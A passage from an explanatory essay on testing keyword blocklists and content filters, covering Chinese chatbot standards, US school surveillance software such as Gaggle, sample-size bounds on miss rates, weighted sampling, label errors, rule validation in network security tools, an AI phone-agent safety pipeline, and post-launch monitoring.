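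A provider that does all this already has most of what it needs to test its keyword library. People have to label at least 1,000 answers, and running the list over those answers would show how many of the harmful ones it matches. The 500 questions that a model should answer would help to estimate false alarms, because they have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health, where a crude list is most likely to block harmless questions. The standard limits how often the model may refuse these questions but not how many may match the keyword library.

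CSET wrote in a December 2025 overview of the Chinese standards that it is unclear how closely companies will follow them while rushing to develop new models. The keyword minimum also appears in an appendix of reference methods, whereas the 90% rule is in the main text.

### Pupils' messages in American schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The software alerts school officials and sometimes the police. Lurye's (2025) Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, found that vendors do not disclose their rates of false alerts. Outsiders can learn these rates only if a school has kept its own records.

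The district of Lawrence, Kansas, had done so. Gaggle alerted it to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them, roughly 800, to be non-issues. Precision was therefore a little over a third. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, so a rule that treated assignments differently might have removed about a quarter of them, but it would also have missed a pupil who revealed a plan in an essay.

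Some of the errors look like simple word or pattern matches. One former pupil said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also reported suspected nudity in a photography class's work, and the pictures were automatically removed from the pupils' online storage. Pupils could show that this was a false alarm only because some had copies on their own devices. Otherwise, the alert might have been counted as a success. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

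A precision of about one-third would be very good for a filter that looks for rare harm in ordinary traffic; in the first section's example, precision was 8%. The false-positive rate may also be very low. If, hypothetically, pupils in Lawrence wrote 5 million messages and documents in those ten months, 800 false alarms would be 0.016% of the harmless ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its software does not flag 99.98% of harmless writing, even though most of the alerts a principal receives are wrong.

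Officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that is right, the district may reasonably think that 800 unnecessary alerts were justified, provided that each led to no more than an awkward conversation and a few minutes' work. A counsellor quoted in Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* sees even less serious alerts as a chance to get to know a pupil. But a group of current and former pupils has sued the district. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, they call the monitoring "drag-net searches and seizures" of pupils who are not suspected of anything.

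The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how adults respond to it. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended, which is to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police. A list or classifier that is tolerable when a counsellor reads every alert first can do serious harm when the law requires schools to report threats immediately.

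Districts also count different things, which makes their figures hard to compare.

| District | What the records count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | incidents that Gaggle reported to the district in ten months | more than 1,200 |
| Polk County, Florida | alerts that the school safety program received in four years | nearly 500 |
| Vancouver, Washington | pupils who were the subject of an alert in one year | nearly 2,200 |

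Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so its safety program received about one alert a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver, about one pupil in ten was the subject of an alert, a rate about 80 times as high. Pupils in Vancouver are unlikely to be 80 times as troubled, so perhaps only the most serious alerts reached Polk County's safety program, or the two districts used different settings. At one Vancouver arts school, about one pupil in four was the subject of an alert. Staff there called in one pupil over a mildly violent scene in a short story, which suggests creative writing may have contributed to the high rate.

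The alerts in Polk County led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows authorities to have a person's mental health examined against their will. This ratio doesn't measure the alerts' precision. An examination shows that someone took the alert seriously, but some of the children examined may not have been in danger, and others who were may have received help without an examination. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

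These records can't be used to measure recall, because each one starts with an alert. To estimate recall, a district could list the serious cases it learned about in other ways, such as from parents, friends or a hospital, and check how many the software had flagged beforehand. The list would still leave out cases that nobody discovered, and many pupils in trouble may write only on private phones that the school doesn't monitor. But the check would require no extra reading of pupils' messages and would provide the first direct evidence of what the software misses.

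### The four cases compared

The school figure in the table is a share of alerts, not a false-positive rate.

| Case | Type of item | Human review | Known recall | Known false-alarm rate | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images in the UK | Hashes of known pictures | Services can remove matches without it; for intimate images, moderators check a share | No rate in Ofcom's announcement; PhotoDNA is poor on cropped copies | No rate in Ofcom's announcement; Ofcom calls errors non-negligible | For intimate images, a review every six months and a written record, with no pass mark |
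| Synthetic DNA orders | Sequences of concern | Usually by the supplier's staff | 97% of the most dangerous altered sequences, after the update | Not shown by the detection rate | Integrated DNA Technologies recommends continual re-evaluation |
| Public chatbots in China | At least 10,000 keywords | People check samples of training data and answers | Not measured by the standard's tests | Not measured by the standard's tests | Pass rates for the model and training data, but only size, coverage and updates for the list |
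| Pupils' messages in US schools | Words, phrases and pictures that suggest danger | School officials, though police may act within hours | Not measurable from alerts alone | Almost two-thirds of alerts in Lawrence | Districts that want error rates have to keep their own records |

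## Tests to pass before deployment

None of the rules in those four sectors makes an operator measure a word list's recall before relying on it. An operator who wants that figure has to plan the test, in roughly this order:

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the harm and the tolerable miss rate | A pass mark that someone picks after seeing the results |
| 2. Sample items from actual use | Good scores on items that don't resemble real traffic |
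| 3. Label them, including items the filter released | Misses that nobody sees, and wrong labels that look like filter errors |
| 4. Test each component | Entries that never match or match too much, and a classifier that fails in one language |
| 5. Test the joined pipeline | Components that pass alone and fail together |
| 6. Test fallback mode on its own | A fallback that doesn't start, or that misses most of what reaches it |
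| 7. Test every list change | An edit that blocks harmless text or breaks the file |
| 8. Monitor | Errors that appear later, as language, traffic or models change |

### What counts as a miss, and how many are tolerable

The written definition of harm should settle borderline cases, such as a scene in a novel where a character builds a bomb. It also has to specify whether the test counts messages or conversations. A person can ask for a dangerous recipe across five harmless-looking messages, and a test that counts single messages would not record a miss.

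The tolerable miss rate depends on how much harm each miss causes. On the service in the earlier examples, which receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, a miss rate of 5% lets through 50 of them, 1% lets through ten and 0.1% lets through one. Fifty missed insults a day may be acceptable, but ten sets of working weapons instructions probably aren't.

The operator also needs a limit on false alarms and can base it on staffing. The ten reviewers in the earlier example can handle 4,800 flags a day. If about 1,000 of those flags are correct, that leaves capacity for 3,800 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.38%.

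### How many harmful items the test needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a filter misses a share p of harmful items, its chance of catching all n items in a test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

A filter that misses 1% of harmful items would catch 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. An operator who sees no misses in 299 harmful items can therefore put an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate with 95% confidence. For n harmful items with no misses, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

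| Upper bound on the miss rate | Harmful items needed, with no misses | Harmful items needed, with one miss | Random messages to read for the no-miss test, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2,995,000 |

The operator has to decide before the test whether to allow a miss, because changing the rule after seeing one makes it easier for a bad filter to pass. A test that allows no misses can reject good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 items without a miss only 22% of the time. Bad filters fail quickly. A list that catches half of harmful messages has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the first five.

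Most of the effort goes into finding the harmful messages. At a minute per message, a reviewer would need 623 eight-hour shifts to read 299,000 random messages and find about 299 harmful ones.

A service needs more harmful test items if the bound has to hold for each group separately. For a 1% bound in each of six languages, both in normal operation and in fallback mode, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 items. If it spread 299 items over the twelve groups, each would get about 25, and a perfect score on 25 items gives a bound of 11%. Even with 299 items in each group, the 95% confidence applies to one group at a time. To be 95% confident about all twelve at once, the service would need 546 items per group, or 6,552 in total.

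The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from the harmful messages the service receives. 299 prompts made by rewording 30 originals may provide little more evidence than 30 independent items, for which the bound is 9.5%.

Word lists are especially easy to fit to a test. If a list misses eight items, the operator can add a word from each and pass the same test, though the list may be hardly any better on new messages. A retest therefore needs new items.

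### Finding rare items without reading everything

To avoid verification bias, testers also have to label some of the items that the filter released. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from the ten words that a simple model associated most strongly with toxic comments. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which people had already labelled toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95% and its precision 58%, but its recall was only 33%. With labels for only the flagged comments, they could have measured the precision but would not have found any of the roughly 67,000 toxic comments that the filter missed.

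Enriched sampling reduces the number of messages that need to be read. A program samples more heavily from messages that a model scores as likely to be harmful, and it records each message's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the image-sharing service Pinterest, which has run it daily for over a year. In three policy areas, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples weighted only by how often people viewed each item. A tenfold gain would cut the 299,000 messages above to about 30,000.

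An enriched sample contains too many obvious cases. To correct for this, the operator gives each item a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection:

miss rate = total weight of missed harmful items / total weight of all harmful items

Suppose reviewers find 220 harmful items in an enriched sample, and the filter missed eight of them.

| Group | Chance of selection | Weight | Harmful items found | Missed by the filter |
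|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring messages | 1 in 10 | 10 | 200 | 4 |
| Low-scoring messages | 1 in 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |

The weighted miss rate is (40 + 400) / (2,000 + 2,000), or 11%. The unweighted rate of 8/220, or 3.6%, is too low because the sampling favoured messages that are easy to recognise.

Reweighting corrects the bias but makes the estimate less precise, since 20 items carry half the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 73, so the 220 items are about as informative as 73 random ones. Even a perfect score on them would give an upper bound of roughly 4%, compared with 1.4% for 220 random items.

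Every message needs some chance of selection, however low its score, or the sample can never include the classifier's most confident misses. It also helps to take the score from a different model than the one under test. Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues narrowed the margin of error by about 46% when they took the score into account, but raising the score to the fourth power made the margin almost three times as wide as with the plain score.

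How much labelling this saves depends on the data. Wei and colleagues used a classifier to sort the released comments into groups and labelled more from the groups where the share of toxic comments was least certain, which saved up to half the labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined score-based sampling with a quota for each group of items. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as 900 random ones would have. On a breast cancer data set, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the quotas made it 1.65 times as efficient.

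### When the labels are wrong

When harmful messages are rare, the reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the filter's. Suppose reviewers label 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. If they recognise 90% of the harmful messages and mistake 0.1% of the harmless ones for harmful, they would mark 900 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect filter would appear to miss those 999, so its measured recall would be 47%.

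Experts can remove most of these errors by rereading only the 1,899 messages marked as harmful, but this won't recover the 100 harmful messages that the reviewers overlooked. If the filter also tends to miss those, perhaps because they use new slang, its measured recall will be too high.

An operator who knows the reviewers' error rates can also correct the total number of harmful messages. Dobi and colleagues use a formula from medical screening for this:

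true share = (measured share − reviewers' false-positive rate) / (reviewers' recall − reviewers' false-positive rate)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the true base rate of 0.1%. The formula doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't replace the second reading when the operator wants to know what the filter missed.

Pinterest now has a language model label its samples, at less than a tenth of the former cost. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the benchmark for such labels, a "golden set" that subject experts put together. Before a new measurement is used, the model's results must come close to the majority vote of three human labels, and people check a random subsample afterwards. These checks help expose mistakes that the labelling model shares with the classifier.

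### Testing rules before they can block anything

Two recent network security systems test each rule before enforcing it. Their procedures also apply to filters for human language, but their error rates don't, because the systems deal with computer traffic.

Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *RULEAUTOPILOT*, had a language model write rules for Suricata, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. Each rule goes through three checks, and the system makes up to three attempts to repair one that fails:

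1. Suricata loads the rule, which exposes syntax errors.
2. The system replays the malicious traffic that prompted the rule, which exposes rules that never match.
3. It replays harmless traffic, which exposes rules that match too much.

The researchers switched the checks on one at a time, using recordings of 1,296 pieces of malware. The F1 score measures how closely the alerts agreed with those from rules written by experts.

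| Checks in use | F1 | False-positive rate on harmless recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Syntax and malicious traffic | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| All three | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Testing rules against malicious traffic accounted for most of the improvement in detection, but false alarms also rose, probably because some repairs made rules broader. Only testing against harmless traffic reduced false alarms. Confirming only that a new blocklist term matches, as Microsoft advises, leaves out the test against harmless traffic.

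The second check tests each rule on the recording it came from, so it doesn't measure recall on new threats. When Rehman and colleagues tried the rules on other samples from the same malware families, F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the experts' rules.

*WAPP* (2026) shows why the harmless items have to resemble real ones. The system it describes protects websites by learning what legitimate input looks like and blocking everything else, so its rules work like allow lists. Each rule gets a confidence score from 0 to 1, which rises with the number of observations, sources and hours supporting it. The system then runs the rule in shadow (record-only) mode and replays both legitimate inputs and attacks.

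According to the paper, even a rule with a high score needs live validation on representative inputs, because the score mainly reflects the amount of evidence, not safety. In a test on 108 artificial inputs, rules that scored 0.59 or more caused no false alarms, while rules that scored 0.48 or less caused 60. But a rule for login names that scored 0.77 blocked 28 of 43 realistic names, which included separators. The artificial inputs had used a narrower range of characters. With a looser setting, the rule let all 43 names through and still blocked all 13 attacks.

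A blocklist can mislead its owner. A thousand reports of abuse containing a word are plenty of evidence against it, but the same word may also appear in ten thousand harmless messages.

Running a new entry in shadow mode on live traffic exposes false alarms before they affect anyone, and it tests the entry on current messages instead of an old test set. The operator reads a sample of the messages that the entry would have blocked. The entry gives no protection during the shadow run, so the method is best for additions to a filter that already works.

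### When parts that pass alone fail together

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-step safety check for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A learned model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the phone carries out low-risk actions at once. Riskier actions go to a second model, which can cancel the action, ask the user to confirm it or have the agent reconsider. The check passes the acceptance test if harmful actions that the phone carries out make up at most 5% of all proposed actions (the harm budget).

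Feng and colleagues tested whether the second step needed a learned model by replacing it with a simple rule-based heuristic and running both versions on 1,075 actions. They tried five fixed risk thresholds and one that their method calibrated on labelled data.

| Second step | Harm at fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 | Harm at the calibrated threshold, 0.952 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based heuristic | 8.37% to 8.56% | 8.84% |
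| Learned model | 4.37% to 5.21% | 5.67% |

The heuristic exceeded the budget at every threshold, by more than chance could explain. Adjusting the first step hardly changed the result, so the only remedies were to improve or remove the heuristic. The learned model stayed within the budget up to a threshold of 0.8.

The learned model's failure at the calibrated threshold is more surprising, because the same threshold had given only 2.42% harm in another of the team's tests. That test apparently counted only the actions that the first step allowed directly. The percentages correspond to 967 such actions, 26 of them harmful. If the first step allowed the same actions in both tests, the learned second step then released another 36, 35 of them harmful. The heuristic released 71, 69 of them harmful. The first step passed on its own, but the pipeline failed because the second step released harmful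 actions that the first had stopped.

A model's measured rate of harmful actions can fall below a limit by chance. The learned model's best result was 47 harmful actions out of 1,075, or 4.37%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.5%. That result would fail an acceptance test that required the upper bound to be below 5%.

To test a whole content filter, the operator sends labelled messages through the same entry point as users' messages and records the final result for each. This also exposes faulty connections, such as a classifier that never receives the messages it is supposed to evaluate.

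### Rehearsing an outage

Gabrielson warns that rarely used fallbacks can hide bugs. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers who run large services, suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload so that their reduced mode gets some use. It also recommends an alert for when too many servers enter that mode. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* compares trying a risky recovery procedure for the first time during an outage to first using a ladder during a fire.

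The operator of a content filter can stage an outage by cutting one server in fifty off from the classifier for an hour. The test should cover all the kinds of failure described earlier, including silent ones, because the pipeline may detect some and not others. To keep users protected during the test, a separate copy of the classifier can score the same messages, and the operator can hold any message that the copy flags but the fallback would have released.

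A rehearsal shows whether the fallback starts and how many harmless messages it blocks, but little about how many harmful ones it misses. On the example service, one server in fifty handles about 833 messages an hour, of which probably only one is harmful. To measure recall, the operator has to collect harmful messages of the kind that reach the fallback in practice, such as very long ones, and run them through it separately.

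A fallback may not need to meet the same limit as the classifier. Suppose the operator tolerates an overall miss rate of 1% and the classifier misses 0.5% of the harmful messages it handles. By the fallback formula given earlier, the fallback can miss about 50% of the harmful messages it receives if it handles 1% of all harmful messages, about 10% if it handles 5%, and 3% if it handles 20%.

The operator should report how often fallback mode starts, how long it lasts, what kinds of messages it handles and its error rates. A list that misses 40% of harmful messages would pass this test if fallback mode handled 1% of messages but fail if it handled 5%, even with the same entries.

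### Can a tested list still change within minutes?

One objection to all this testing is that it removes the main advantage of a blocklist, which is speed. Moderators facing a flood of abusive messages can't wait for reviewers to label 3,588 items before blocking a phrase.

But most of the time goes into building the test set, which the operator can reuse for many changes. At 0.01 milliseconds per message, the keyword-scan speed quoted earlier, a program can run a new list over 3,588 labelled items in well under a second. It can also run the old and new lists over last week's traffic, so that a person only has to read the messages whose verdict changed. Google's *Testing for Reliability* argues that good tests speed up releases, because blocking faulty changes keeps the faults away from users, and the resulting reliability encourages developers to release new features faster.

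For real emergencies, the operator can allow a shortcut:

1. Before the entry goes live, a program runs it on a million archived messages, nearly all of them harmless, which takes about ten seconds. A person skims the matches.
2. The entry goes live with an expiry date, for example three days later.
3. Before that date, the operator runs the full test and either makes the entry permanent, narrows it or lets it lapse.

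The quick test can focus on harmless text because a valid new entry can't lower recall. If the entry matches none of a million harmless messages, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is about three in a million.

The expiry date limits the damage if the quick test misses a faulty entry. An entry that wrongly matches one harmless message in 10,000 would block about 300 messages in three days on the example service, but more than 36,000 if it stayed on the list for a year.

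Removing an expired entry can lower recall. If everyone forgets to run the full test, the filter may start letting the attack through again on the fourth day. That is tolerable for insults, but for weapons instructions it would be safer to hold messages that match an expired entry for review until someone makes a decision.

### Watching for misses after launch

Counting blocked messages is a poor way to monitor a filter. If the example filter starts missing 300 harmful messages a day instead of 100, it still flags 10,890 messages. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitor to find missed harm without human labels. It uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong.

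The team tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 by adding messages with ten kinds of harm that were absent from the monitor's training. It detected all ten, but at the median alarm the added messages made up 11.5% of traffic. That is more than a hundred times the base rate in the example, so such a monitor might detect a sudden surge in new attacks but miss a slow increase in something rare. After an alarm, the team updated the monitoring layer, which can also correct the classifier's verdicts, and accepted the update only if it passed on labelled items not used to fit it. This restored performance in 79 of 100 trials without retraining the classifier.

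When harm is rare, people or a well-tested labelling model have to keep checking what the filter releases. For Meta's *prevalence metric*, reviewers label a sample of what users saw on Facebook and Instagram to estimate how much of it broke the rules. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, which is enough to detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. If a change triggers an alert, the team relabels the same sample and has experts check the most influential items before accepting that the change is real. User reports would be a poor substitute, since Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and measured prevalence.

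A smaller service can't label on that scale, but it could repeat the 299-item test a few times a year with new items. It should also repeat the test whenever the classifier changes.
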